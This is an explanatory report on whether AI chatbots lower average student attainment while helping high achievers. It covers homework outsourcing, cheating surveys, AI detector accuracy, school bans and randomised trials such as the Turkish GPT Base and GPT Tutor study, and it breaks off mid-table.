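# AI tutors and learning: effects on average attainment and on high achievers

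## What the question is and how learning is measured

Students use generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, to solve school maths problems, write essays, and explain how to do either. A student who hands the work over misses the practice it was set to provide, while a student who asks for an explanation and then does the work may learn more than from the textbook alone. Researchers disagree about the overall effect on learning across a class or a country, and about which students gain and which lose.

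One possibility is that AI lowers average attainment while raising the attainment of high achievers. Attainment means what a student can do without help, which schools usually measure with a closed-book exam. Average attainment is a group's mean score, and high achievers are students who had high scores before AI use began. In a personal blog post, *How I See AI Affecting Education*, Miessler (2025) predicts that AI will by default "magnify gaps between good and bad students". This is a weaker claim, because gaps would also grow if everyone's attainment fell and high achievers' fell least.

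Invented scores for three students show how a mean can fall while its top member rises.

| Student | Without AI | With AI: widening | With AI: compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 86 | 66 |
| Ben | 60 | 52 | 50 |
| Carla | 40 | 30 | 34 |
| Mean | 60 | 56 | 50 |
| Gap, top to bottom | 40 | 56 | 32 |

Under widening, Ana gains 6 points, Ben and Carla lose a total of 18, and the mean drops to 56. Under compression, the mean drops further, but Ana loses the most and the gap shrinks. The average falls in both cases, so testing the claim requires separate results for strong and weak students. It also requires a good estimate of the "without AI" scores, since no student can be observed both with and without AI in the same school year.

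### Work done with AI and work done without it

Attainment refers only to what a student can do alone. A student who completes a worksheet correctly with a chatbot's help has performed well, but may not be able to do it without help. The OECD (2026) similarly notes in its *Digital Education Outlook* that doing a task well with generative AI does not automatically lead to learning.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, measured both performance and attainment in the same people. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as CRISPR gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some students could use AI and the rest could not. The researchers used this essay to measure performance. To measure attainment, they gave a test straight afterwards and another test and essay a week later, all without AI.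 Students who had AI write for them got better marks on the first essay than the group without AI, but that advantage had gone a week later. Only 9 percent of the AI users did this, so the result comes from a handful of people.

Studies that don't distinguish performance with AI from learning can report gains that disappear when students lose access to the tool. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which pools studies of programming education, finds that whether the test allowed AI explains about 45 percent of the variation in measured learning effects. No other feature it examined explained a significant share. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, from Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, cites a review that found more than 800 relevant papers but only 20 high-quality causal studies. Most of the studies measured short-term task performance.

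Homework marks used to be a rough guide to attainment, because students who got the homework right had usually done the work themselves. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 secondary-school students in a county in central China. Among students who did not use AI, higher homework scores still went with higher exam scores. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, higher homework scores went with lower exam scores. AI users who scored 20 percent above the average spent about 43 minutes on their homework, compared with 62 minutes for those with average scores.

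Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, found a similar reversal in data from ALEKS, an online maths platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which a student must work by hand on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer on word problems, relative to graph problems, rose by 85 percent on unsupervised college placement tests and fell by 25 percent on supervised ones. The unsupervised scores alone would have suggested that students were improving. The supervised estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 6,698 answers, and the data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from 2 to 44 percent.

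Studies of single classes report more striking results but leave more room for other explanations. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Wang, Xia and Ye, 2025) describes two Calculus III classes with homework averages of 99 and 97 and supervised final exam averages of 57 and 53. But the same classes averaged about 82 on a supervised midterm, so much of the drop must come from a harder final or weaker understanding of the later material. The study also has no classes from before ChatGPT for comparison. Its better-supported finding is that nearly everyone's homework mark was close to 100, so the marks did little to distinguish between students.

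*What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) examines a Brown University class in which 54 of 59 students scored above 90 on the midterm and then between zero and 95 on the final. The professor had made students take the final without AI, according to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*. A harder final would have lowered everyone's mark but kept the students in roughly the same order. Instead, midterm and final marks were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This is partly because the midterm marks were crowded near the top, which left little order to preserve.

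It is less clear whether the damage extends from homework marks to course grades. In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (2026), Chirikov studied more than 500,000 grades at a Texas university and found that the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses heavy on writing and coding, with larger rises where homework counted for more of the grade. "We have a C student who is now an A student," Chirikov told Axios (*The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework*, 2026).

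Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, ran a similar analysis at the University of Michigan and found no robust rise in grades. Grades tracked students' pre-college test scores about as well as before. One likely reason is that teachers had been shifting weight from take-home work back to supervised assessment since the pandemic. A course grade that includes exams can stay informative even after homework grades no longer are. Stable grades don't prove that learning was stable, because an exam grade depends on how the teacher sets and marks the exam.

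### Ways of using AI on the same problem

Suppose Maya, who is fourteen, has this homework problem. One gym charges $30 to join and $15 a month. Another has no joining fee and charges $20 a month. After how many months will they have cost the same? Her teacher wants her to practise turning a word problem into an equation (30 + 15m = 20m) and solving it (m = 6).

Maya can paste the problem into an answer-giving chatbot, a general AI assistant that supplies full solutions on request, and copy out "6 months". This takes a few seconds and earns full marks. Doing this is outsourcing, which means the AI does the task and she skips the practice.

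Maya can also use the chatbot to study. She writes 30 + 15m = 20, gets a negative number of months, and asks the chatbot what she missed. It explains that the second gym's bill grows every month too. She corrects the equation, solves it, and asks for another problem like it. This is study use, which covers explanations, hints, practice questions and feedback, as long as the student still does the work.

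A guided tutor is an AI system designed to give hints and ask questions without giving full solutions. If Maya pastes in the problem and demands the answer, the tutor asks what each gym costs in total after one month, then after two. She calculates $45 and $20, then $60 and $40, notices that the gap shrinks by $5 a month, and works out the equation from there.

The type of AI tool a student is given does not determine how they use it. Maya can keep asking a guided tutor for hints until the last one gives away the full solution, or open an ordinary chatbot in another tab. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a 2024 working paper on a trial in a Turkish high school, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues built an answer-giving chatbot and a guided tutor, both on GPT-4. They kept a teacher and a staff member in every session to stop students from opening other applications, but a student at home has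 no such supervision.

Researchers name and detect these uses differently. Contractor and Reyes read students' chat logs and sorted users into "augmentation" (61 percent, roughly study use), "automation" (9 percent, outsourcing) and a mixed group (27 percent). Strömberg and colleagues had no logs, so they counted an AI user as outsourcing when the homework took under 50 minutes, less time than the fastest non-users needed. Logs give better evidence of what a student did, but homework times can be used to classify thousands of students at once.

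### How studies measure an effect

Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers usually convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, AI access raised scores on the immediate unaided test by 7.2 percentage points, or 0.28 SD, since one SD was about 26 points. A gain of 0.25 SD moves a student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile, and the US government's What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research, calls an effect of that size "substantively important", according to the University of Florida's *Glossary of Terms* (2024). The American Institute for Boys and Men estimates that tutoring raises achievement by about 0.29 SD on average.

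Effects measured in standard deviations (SD) can mislead when the spread of scores differs. Strömberg and colleagues report that exam scores in China fell by 20 percent, or 1.4 SD, after students took up AI. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* compares this loss with a gain of 0.31 SD from AI tutoring in Nigeria. But the Chinese figure uses each student's average over seven to nine subjects, and these averages vary much less than marks in a single subject. On the more usual single-subject scale, the loss is about half as large, at around 0.7 SD, which is still more than double the Nigerian gain.

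A randomised controlled trial assigns students or classes to a tool by chance, so that researchers can attribute later differences to the tool. In the Turkish trial, the school had already placed nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes at random. Bastani and colleagues gave some classes the answer-giving chatbot, some the guided tutor, and the rest only their books and notes. All the classes then took the same kind of closed-book exam.

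Some students never use the tool they are given. An intention-to-treat analysis still counts them in the group assigned that tool. Leaving out the students who gave up would make almost any product look better. In the Turkish trial, Bastani and colleagues kept five class sessions in the analysis that did not use their assigned tool, in some cases because laptops arrived late. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, about 70 percent of the students allowed to use AI did so, and the 7.2-point gain is an average that includes those who didn't. If the other 30 percent gained nothing, the users gained about 10 points on average. A school's average therefore depends as much on take-up, the share of students who use a tool as much and in the way its designers intended, as on the quality of the tool.

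Without random assignment, researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time among adopters with the change among non-adopters. In the Chinese data, average homework time fell from 64 to about 45 minutes among students who adopted AI and stayed at 64 among those who never did, so the estimated effect is a 19-minute drop.

The method assumes that, without AI, the adopters' marks would have changed in the same way as the non-adopters'. The World Bank article gives an example of how this could be wrong. Some children's marks drop when their parents leave to work elsewhere, and those children might start using AI at the same time. Strömberg and colleagues respond that only five students who were not using AI saw their marks fall by at least 20 percent over six months. The World Bank article acknowledges that such shocks cannot explain the whole effect, but adds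 that the true effect could be somewhat smaller than estimated.

### Three meanings of "top student"

Miessler's "good students" could be those with high scores, those with strong motivation, or those skilled at managing their own study. People debating AI and schooling tend to treat these as the same group.

Researchers use the term "prior achievement" for high scores earned before the AI tool was introduced. Motivation is different, since a student with average marks may want to understand algebra more than a top student who cares only about marks. Managing one's own study means noticing what one has not understood, choosing what to practise, and checking answers before trusting them. A quick student can reach the top of a class without needing to do much of this.

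In the Chinese county, Strömberg and colleagues defined high achievers as the top third on exams in September 2022, before almost anyone there used AI. The AI users who kept spending as long on homework as non-users, and who did about as well in exams, had earlier scores close to average, so they were not especially likely to be high achievers. Possible reasons for their persistence include motivation, closer monitoring by parents, and greater skill in learning with AI. Strömberg and colleagues consider motivation less likely because the students who outsourced their homework had similar earlier scores. That reasoning works only if earlier scores are a good sign of motivation, and they may not be.

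Evidence from university students suggests the opposite. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports that students with stronger prior knowledge were more likely to question the AI and take the lead in working with it, and that they tended to benefit more. After accounting for this behaviour, the link between prior knowledge and exam score is substantially weaker. High scorers may gain partly because many of them have good study habits. However, the students took the exam straight after a single controlled session, and their habits there may not match how teenagers do a term's homework.

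Most studies measure only prior scores, because schools already have them, while measuring motivation and study skill requires surveys or chat logs. Even Zumel Dumlao and colleagues, who tried six ways of identifying stronger students at Michigan, based all six on earlier academic performance. One advantage of defining top students by their scores from before AI arrived is that the claim that they gain can be tested. If "top students" meant those who use AI to study and do the work themselves, that claim would be close to true by definition.

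## How students use AI for schoolwork, and how much of it is cheating

In the OECD's mostly rich member countries, 46 percent of 15-year-olds use an AI chatbot every week to help them learn. The figure comes from the OECD's PISA 2025, an international test of more than 760,000 students whose questionnaire asked about AI for the first time. About one student in five uses AI almost daily, and 14 percent never or almost never use it for schoolwork, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*.

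Of the four purposes listed in the questionnaire, students most often chose "to help me learn", followed by preliminary research on a new topic, drafting text for written assignments, and summarising a text they had to read. In 20 countries and economies, more than half of students used AI for drafting at most twice a year.

Surveys find that most US teenagers use AI for schoolwork, but their estimates range from 54 to 84 percent. The Pew Research Center's figure is 54 percent, with 44 percent using it for some of their work and 10 percent for most or all of it (Small, 2026, *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'*). The College Board, which runs the SAT, found that 84 percent of high school students had used generative AI for homework in 2025 (Brief AI, 2026, *College Board*). A Common Sense Media survey of 13- to 17-year-olds found that 70 percent use AI for schoolwork, with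 63 percent using it "to get answers" and 35 percent to fix or improve an answer they already have (O'Neill, 2026, *70% of teens admit to using AI for schoolwork*). The phrase "to get answers" is ambiguous, since it could include students who work a problem themselves and then check it against a chatbot.

Generative AI use is nearly universal among university students in some places and well short of that in others. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025 and found that 94 percent had used generative AI to help with assessed work. At St. Olaf, a small college in Minnesota, 28 percent of students had not used it at all that school year (St. Olaf College, *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey*, 2026).

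The UK survey asked students both what they had done and what they considered acceptable.

| Use of AI for assessed work (UK undergraduates) | Have done it | Call it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Explain concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarise an article | 49% | 50% |
| Suggest research ideas | 40% | 46% |
| Structure their thoughts | 39% | 43% |
| Generate text, then edit it before including it | 25% | 23% |
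| Include AI text directly | 12% | 15% |

Including AI text directly is the least common of these uses, but it rose from 3 percent in 2024 to 8 percent in 2025 and 12 percent in the latest survey. The share of students who consider it acceptable rose from 3 to 6 to 15 percent over the same period.

### Cheating and avoiding the work are different things

Whether a student's use of AI is cheating depends on the rules, which vary from one classroom to the next. Nearly everyone agrees that handing in a chatbot's essay as one's own is cheating, but there is much less agreement about uses that fall between that and ordinary spell-checking. Kappan, an education magazine, reports that 49 percent of students in one survey of US schools used AI to generate ideas in 2024–25 and 40 percent used it to revise or improve their work. It adds that teachers and students often can't tell whether these uses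 count as cheating.

In interviews for *It's OK Because* (2026), which examines how college students justify using AI in their writing, several participants didn't know their course's AI policy. One admitted to never having thought about it.

Whether a student breaks a rule is also a poor indicator of whether the student learns. Maya, the fourteen-year-old with the gym problem, could do any of the following in a week.

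| What Maya does | Breaks a rule? | Skips the practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Pastes in the gym problem and copies the answer | Usually | Yes |
| Reads an AI summary in place of a chapter her teacher set | Often not | Yes |
| Asks for a full worked solution, then writes it out in her own words | Depends on the teacher | Mostly |
| Gets one hint on a take-home test for which her teacher banned AI | Yes | Mostly not |
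| Tries the problem, then asks what she missed | Usually not | No |

Surveys about cheating are designed to detect the uses in the first and fourth rows. They miss the second, which may reduce Maya's learning more than the hint does. Surveys about AI use count the second and last rows together, and Maya could truthfully tick PISA's "to help me learn" for either. Half of UK undergraduates have had AI summarise an article, but the survey doesn't separate those who used the summary to decide whether to read the article from those who never read it.

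Asking students whether they avoided the work wouldn't solve this, because a student who has followed a worked solution often feels that she understood it. She won't find out otherwise until she has to solve a similar problem alone.

### What students admit to, before and after ChatGPT

Cheating was common before chatbots. About 64 percent of the more than 70,000 US high school students surveyed between 2002 and 2015 had cheated on a test, according to Piedmont Exedra's *High school cheating increase from ChatGPT?* (2024). Paying someone else to do the work was also becoming more common. *Accused* (2023), a study of students facing allegations of using ChatGPT, cites a review in which an average of 3.5 percent of students reported doing this in studies since 1978, compared with 15.7 percent in studies since 2014. The pandemic then moved many exams online, and the share of students admitting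 to cheating in online exams rose from 30 to 55 percent, according to another review cited in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*.

The best-known surveys find little change in cheating after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Researchers at Stanford and the nonprofit Challenge Success ask high school students anonymously about specific acts, such as copying material word for word in the past month, and avoid the word "cheat". *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024) compares answers from the same three schools before and after the release and finds cheating relatively stable. *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026) surveyed 4,354 students in six schools a year later, and cheating was still stable, according to Rismanchian and colleagues. Denise Pope, who has run such surveys for more than a decade, thinks students answer honestly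 and, if anything, under-report.

These results are good evidence that ChatGPT didn't turn many honest students into cheats, but weaker evidence about how much work students now hand over to AI. When 60 to 70 percent of students already admit to some form of cheating, that share has little room to rise. It also doesn't reflect how often each student cheats. A student who copied a friend's worksheet once a month in 2021 and now pastes every assignment into a chatbot counts as one cheater both then and now.

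The data are also old. Chatbots became able to handle images and audio in May 2024, and in September 2024 new reasoning models began to solve tasks teachers had thought were safe from AI (Times Higher Education, 2026). The second-year survey took place at about the time of the first change, so it measured cheating with much weaker tools than students have now.

In the UK, 12 percent of students admit to including AI text directly, but other surveys of university students have found higher figures for AI cheating. Rismanchian and colleagues cite two that were designed to make confessing easier, in which 20 to 34 percent of students said they had used AI to cheat. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (Delphino, 2025) surveyed a large computer science class anonymously, and more than a quarter of respondents admitted to AI plagiarism. Delphino also invited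 students to be interviewed, but only one agreed.

Even anonymous surveys may greatly underestimate students' AI use. Rismanchian and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers tracked how 70 undergraduates completed their coursework. A fifth relied heavily on chatbots for every written assignment in a philosophy course. More than half of the students with clear signs of AI use denied it. The sample was small, and the researchers had to judge what counted as a clear sign, but if denial is nearly that common among students generally, surveys could be missing half of AI use or more.

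### Evidence that doesn't depend on confession

The time students spend on a problem is harder to misreport. Rismanchian and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that owns the ALEKS maths platform, analysed 3.2 million student learning records from the platform between 2015 and 2025. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students took on word problems fell relative to the time they took on graph problems, which are harder to hand to a chatbot. The relative drop was 31 percent in high school, 27 percent in college and 9 percent in middle school. There was no change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

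On the college placement tests, time spent on word problems fell by about 12 percent when students worked at home but didn't fall at all under supervision. This is strong evidence that AI, rather than students getting faster at word problems, accounts for most of the change. It doesn't show how many students are involved, though. A 27 percent drop could mean that a quarter of students finish in seconds and the rest work as before, or that everyone uses AI a little.

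Higher marks on take-home work than on supervised work don't show that students used AI, because students did better unsupervised long before ChatGPT. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* cites a meta-analysis of 49 studies in which unsupervised test takers scored 0.20 SD higher, mostly on questions whose answers were easy to look up.

Whether the same students do well with and without supervision is more informative. In older studies, students' unsupervised and supervised marks had a correlation of nearly 0.6, compared with 0.06 in the Brown University economics class. Other details of that case are also hard to explain without cheating. Enrolment rose from the usual 30 or so to 86 after the professor announced a take-home midterm. When he later announced a supervised final, 27 students dropped the course or didn't turn up, and about 22 of them had scored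 100 on the midterm. Many exam papers proved one result by the same needlessly convoluted argument, which ChatGPT also produced when the professor gave it the questions.

The professor concluded that at least 50 students had cheated. The scores can't show how many students cheated, or which ones, because a final on different material would also have changed the students' ranking. They also come from a single course, taught in the aftermath of a shooting on campus. Other teachers' accounts offer even less evidence. Rogelberg (2026), in *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%*, quotes a Canadian law professor who became convinced that his students had cheated when 8 percent got perfect marks on the multiple-choice section and then struggled with the essay. He may be right, but an anecdote like this can't show how common cheating is.

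In Chirikov's Texas grade records, the rise in A grades in courses heavy on writing and coding came almost entirely from those where homework counted for a lot. The rise was under 2 points where homework counted for little, which could have been chance, and 16 points larger where it counted for more. If students had really learned more, they would also have done better in courses graded mainly by exams. Chirikov also found no rise in courses with many oral presentations, where AI is less help.

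Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd (2026), in *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, studied about 37,000 students at an Israeli university and found a smaller effect. Marks in courses graded largely on work done at home rose by roughly 1 point out of 100, relative to courses graded by exams and lab work. A stricter comparison, which matched similar courses, gave an estimate of about half a point for the second year after ChatGPT's release, which could be due to chance. These averages include students who did not use AI. Hausman and colleagues estimate that those who did gained about 3.5 points in the first year.

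### How reliable AI detectors are

Many schools use software that estimates whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Independent tests of these detectors, reviewed in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, have had mixed results. In 2023 Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested fourteen detectors and found overall accuracy below 80 percent. The detectors mistook about a fifth of AI-written passages for human work, and about half when someone had edited the text or paraphrased it with software. In 2026 Van Vlasselaer and colleagues tested four newer tools on 160 documents. They found that false accusations were rare and that one tool did well even on disguised text, but they still advised against using a detector as the only evidence in a serious case.

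Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags only 2 percent of honest ones. If a university runs 1,000 essays through it, 100 of them AI-written, the detector flags 80 of the AI-written essays and 18 of the honest ones. Nearly one in five of the flagged essays is honest, and 20 AI-written essays go undetected.

AI detectors make more errors with some groups of writers than with others. In 2023, Liang and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 essays by non-native English speakers and 88 by American eighth graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61 percent of the non-native speakers' essays as AI-written and almost none of the eighth graders'. Newer detectors may have corrected this, but a university with many foreign students would want proof before using them. In a UK survey, 42 percent of undergraduates said the risk of being accused of cheating made them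 less likely to use AI. Some students who say they never use AI also worry about being accused, and avoid certain words in their essays.

AI detectors are of little use for measuring how much schoolwork students outsource overall. They can't identify AI use in a column of correct maths answers, and they can miss an AI essay that a student has reworded, even though she skipped the thinking the essay was meant to require.

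### Who outsources, and why

There is little direct evidence on whether weaker students outsource more than stronger ones. In the Chinese county, about 80 percent of AI users outsourced their homework, and their earlier scores were similar to those of the users who kept doing the work themselves. At the Israeli university, the boost from AI was largest among the lowest-scoring students, and the chance of failing a course fell by about 30 percent. In Texas, the change was near the top. More than half of the extra A grades were matched by a drop in A-minus and B-plus grades, and the share of Cs hardly moved. The Israeli and Texas results may conflict less than they appear to, because only about 3 percent of the Texas grades were Ds or Fs to begin with. Neither study observed who was using AI, so both are consistent with students of every level outsourcing work and improving their grades where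 they had room to.

Family background is more clearly linked to AI use in general than to outsourcing. Across OECD countries, frequent users tend to come from better-off families and non-users from poorer ones. In the UK, 59 percent of students from professional and managerial households use tools such as ChatGPT to generate text, compared with 51 percent from working-class households. But at St. Olaf, students who are the first in their family to attend college are more likely than others to use AI often.

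Better-off students also get more help in using AI well. In PISA, they were more likely to have had lessons in which they judged the quality of AI-generated information. In autumn 2024, 67 percent of low-poverty US school districts reported training teachers in AI, compared with 39 percent of high-poverty districts, according to Brief AI. If guidance steers students towards using AI to study, poorer students could outsource more of their work to it even while using it less overall, but no survey cited here measures that.

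In PISA, students who used AI daily reported the most curiosity, whatever they used it for, and weekly users generally reported the most motivation to learn, so heavy users are not simply students who have stopped caring about school. These are self-reports, though, and a curious student may well use AI to get through a dull assignment faster.

Students give practical reasons for using AI. In the UK, 47 percent said that improving the quality of their work made them more likely to use it, and 45 percent said the same of saving time. Only 19 percent said they learned more with it. One student in *It's OK Because*, who believed that relying on AI was damaging their ability to talk to people, explained why they kept doing it: "I just want this assignment done, and that's it." Challenge Success (2026) traces cheating to heavy workloads, dull material and distant teachers. These problems existed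 before AI, but chatbots made it much easier for students to respond to them by cheating.

Only 14 percent of UK students cited other students' use of AI as a reason for their own. Students report more pressure when asked a different way. Dartmouth (2026) surveyed 1,003 US college students in September 2026, and 39 percent felt they had to use AI because their peers did. Only 11 percent said they used AI to find answers to problem sets, but 49 percent thought their peers did.

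Dartmouth's researchers suggest that publishing the real figures would relieve some of this pressure, which assumes that the 11 percent is right and the 49 percent is an exaggeration. But both can be right, because they measure different things. If 11 percent of students look up answers, there is about an even chance that at least one in a group of six friends does, and the other five may well know. The Pew finding that nearly 60 percent of teenagers say students at their school cheat with AI often likewise measures how visible cheating is, and a few students who cheat openly can make it very visible.

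### What schools have done

Universities have mostly responded by supervising more. Princeton cut its scheduled take-home finals from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 a year later, and in May 2026 its faculty voted to put a proctor in every in-person exam. In the UK, 65 percent of undergraduates say AI has changed how they are assessed a lot. At the Israeli university, nearly all students were using AI when Hausman and colleagues surveyed staff in spring 2025, but teachers had barely changed their courses.

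Supervising exams makes marks meaningful again, but it doesn't make up for the practice students skipped beforehand. On the supervised ALEKS placement tests, students still got more of the word problems wrong than before. Knowing that the final will be supervised might persuade students to do their own homework, but none of these studies tests that.

An alternative is to set work that chatbots can't easily do. Rismanchian and colleagues recommend this because it needs no invigilators, whose cost would fall hardest on poor institutions. They also warn that the range of work AI can do keeps growing, and it has already grown a lot. Current AI agents can read a graph and operate a web page, so the problems their study used as an AI-proof comparison may not stay AI-proof for long.

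In September 2026, New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, 2026). It is too early to tell from exam results whether either policy helps. A Fordham Institute report in November called for stricter limits on phones and other personal devices as well, because many students still use them to cheat (Modan, *Majority of students report misusing tech during school hours*, 2026).

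Phone bans are the closest precedent for AI bans in schools. Almost half of students in OECD countries now attend schools that don't allow phones on the premises, up from 34 percent in 2022. In schools with a phone ban, 27 percent of students say digital devices distract their classmates in most science lessons, compared with 32 percent in schools with neither a ban nor subject-specific guidelines. Average science and reading scores changed no differently in countries where bans spread than in other countries. An AI ban differs from a phone ban because students do most of their outsourcing to AI at home, where schools can't control which websites they open. New York's ban also leaves out high school students, whose time spent on word problems dropped the most in the ALEKS data, and covers the ages at which it dropped the least.

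## What happens when a chatbot gives students the answers

A student who copies a chatbot's answer hands in the same work as one who solved the problem, but skips the steps that would have helped her solve the next one. Maya, the fourteen-year-old with the gym problem, goes through four of those steps when she works alone: she recalls that she has to multiply a monthly charge by the number of months, attempts an equation, leaves the m out of the second gym's bill, and corrects the error when the number of months comes out negative.

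If she pastes the problem into a chatbot and copies out "6 months", she does none of this. If she asks for a full solution and reads it, she sees the right equation, but she hasn't had to recall anything and doesn't find out that she would have left out the m.

### Why recalling and attempting matter

People remember something better after recalling it than after seeing it again. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, gave university students a short passage to learn over four study periods. One group read it in all four. Another read it in the first and spent the other three writing down whatever they could remember, without seeing the passage again. Five minutes later, the re-readers remembered 83 percent of the passage's ideas and the other group remembered 71 percent. A week later, the re-readers remembered 40 percent and the other group remembered 61 percent. The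 re-readers had been more confident that they would remember the passage.

In *Improving Students' Learning With Effective Learning Techniques*, Dunlosky, Rawson and colleagues (2013) reviewed research on ten ways of studying. The two they rated most useful were practice testing, which includes flashcards and practice problems, and spreading study out over time. They gave low ratings to rereading, highlighting and summarising. Practice testing helped learners of different ages and abilities, so strong students would probably lose something by skipping it too.

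Reading a solution can still be useful. In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*, Sweller and Cooper (1985) gave some students solved algebra problems to study, each followed by a similar problem to solve. These students spent less time learning than students who solved every problem themselves, and were then faster on similar test problems. Unlike a student who copies her homework, though, they had to attempt a problem after each example.

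Microsoft sells AI tools to schools, but in its evidence review, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), it similarly concludes that students who depend too heavily on chatbots form weaker memories. According to the review, students also may not develop reasoning skills if they use AI to avoid the struggle that builds them.

### The trial in Turkey

Bastani and colleagues tested how being able to get answers on request affects students' exam scores. Their trial, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, involved nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 percent of the semester's maths.

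Every session began with the teacher reviewing a topic at the board. Students then worked on practice problems and finished with a closed-book exam. Each exam problem resembled a practice problem. In grade 11, for example, students practised finding the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, and on the exam they had to find the line through (1, −2) perpendicular to −x + 2y = 4. Outside graders marked the practice and the exam, and both counted towards students' grades.

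The classes differed only in the help they had during practice. The researchers instructed the answer-giving chatbot, GPT Base, to help with the problem and follow the student's instructions. They told the guided tutor, GPT Tutor, to ask what the student had done so far, give as small a hint as possible, and never provide the full solution. They also gave GPT Tutor the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers.

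| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Answer-giving chatbot (GPT Base) | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| Guided tutor (GPT Tutor) | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (about the same) |

Students with the answer-giving chatbot did much better in practice but worse in the exam. They scored 17 percent lower in the exam, a loss of 5.4 marks out of 100. This is about 0.19 SD, which would move a median student to about the 42nd percentile. The data are consistent with a loss of anywhere from 1 to 10 marks. A simpler comparison, which the researchers had registered before the trial, gave a loss of 3.5 marks.

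Students with the guided tutor more than doubled their practice scores, but did only about as well in the exam as students with books. Short accounts of the trial often leave this group out. The education think tank FutureEd writes that students who used AI to study maths learned less than those who practised without it, but that is true only of students who used the answer-giving chatbot.

### What students asked for

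How students used the chatbots, as recorded in the chat logs, explains much of the difference. Students with the answer-giving chatbot usually began by pasting in the question or asking for the answer. Such messages made up 49 to 68 percent of first messages in each of the four sessions, and their share did not steadily fall. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, says that students tend to use ordinary chatbots as "an answer machine" (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*).

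Students with the guided tutor also started by pasting in questions, but by the fourth session their most common opening message was an answer they had worked out themselves. They sent more messages per problem and spent about two minutes longer per session than students with the answer-giving chatbot, who spent about 15 minutes.

When Bastani and colleagues asked the answer-giving chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51 percent of the time. They found no sign that students' exam losses came from learning wrong methods from the chatbot. If they had, students should have lost more on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot usually got wrong.

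Students also copied the chatbot's arithmetic mistakes into their practice work about as readily as its mistakes in method. They knew enough arithmetic to catch those mistakes, so they probably weren't checking the solutions, or perhaps even reading them. If the problem was copying, a more accurate chatbot would have raised practice scores without raising exam scores much. Current models solve problems like these almost every time.

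The guided tutor did no harm, but it both withheld answers and had the correct solutions to work from, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of the two. The evidence on copying suggests that withholding answers mattered more.

### Whether strong students lost less

The researchers compared students above and below the median of the previous year's grades. With the answer-giving chatbot, the lower half lost about 4.2 marks in the exam and the upper half about 6.8. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are consistent with the upper half losing anywhere from 7 marks more than the lower half to 2 marks fewer. During practice, the chatbot had raised the lower half's scores by 18 marks and the upper half's by 10. The lower half's larger gain did not carry over to the exam, where the spread of scores was about the same with or without AI.

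The main results leave out the honours classes because the school hadn't assigned students to them at random. Including them raises the average exam loss slightly, to 6.4 marks. So strong students probably lost marks too, but the trial is too small to show whether they lost more than others.

The school's students were also fairly advantaged. About three-quarters had two parents with college degrees, and more than 60 percent had private tutors. Even the lower half may have had more help at home than most students in Turkey, and the results could differ in a school where few families can pay for tutoring.

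### Newer trials with newer models

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Some could use an AI assistant in a sidebar while working on a series of problems, and the rest worked alone. The assistant ran on GPT-5, which is far more capable than GPT-4, and it had been given the solution to each problem, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant, and everyone worked on three more problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so the researchers treated skipping as giving up.

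| Task | People analysed | Solved unaided, after AI | Solved unaided, never had AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 SD |
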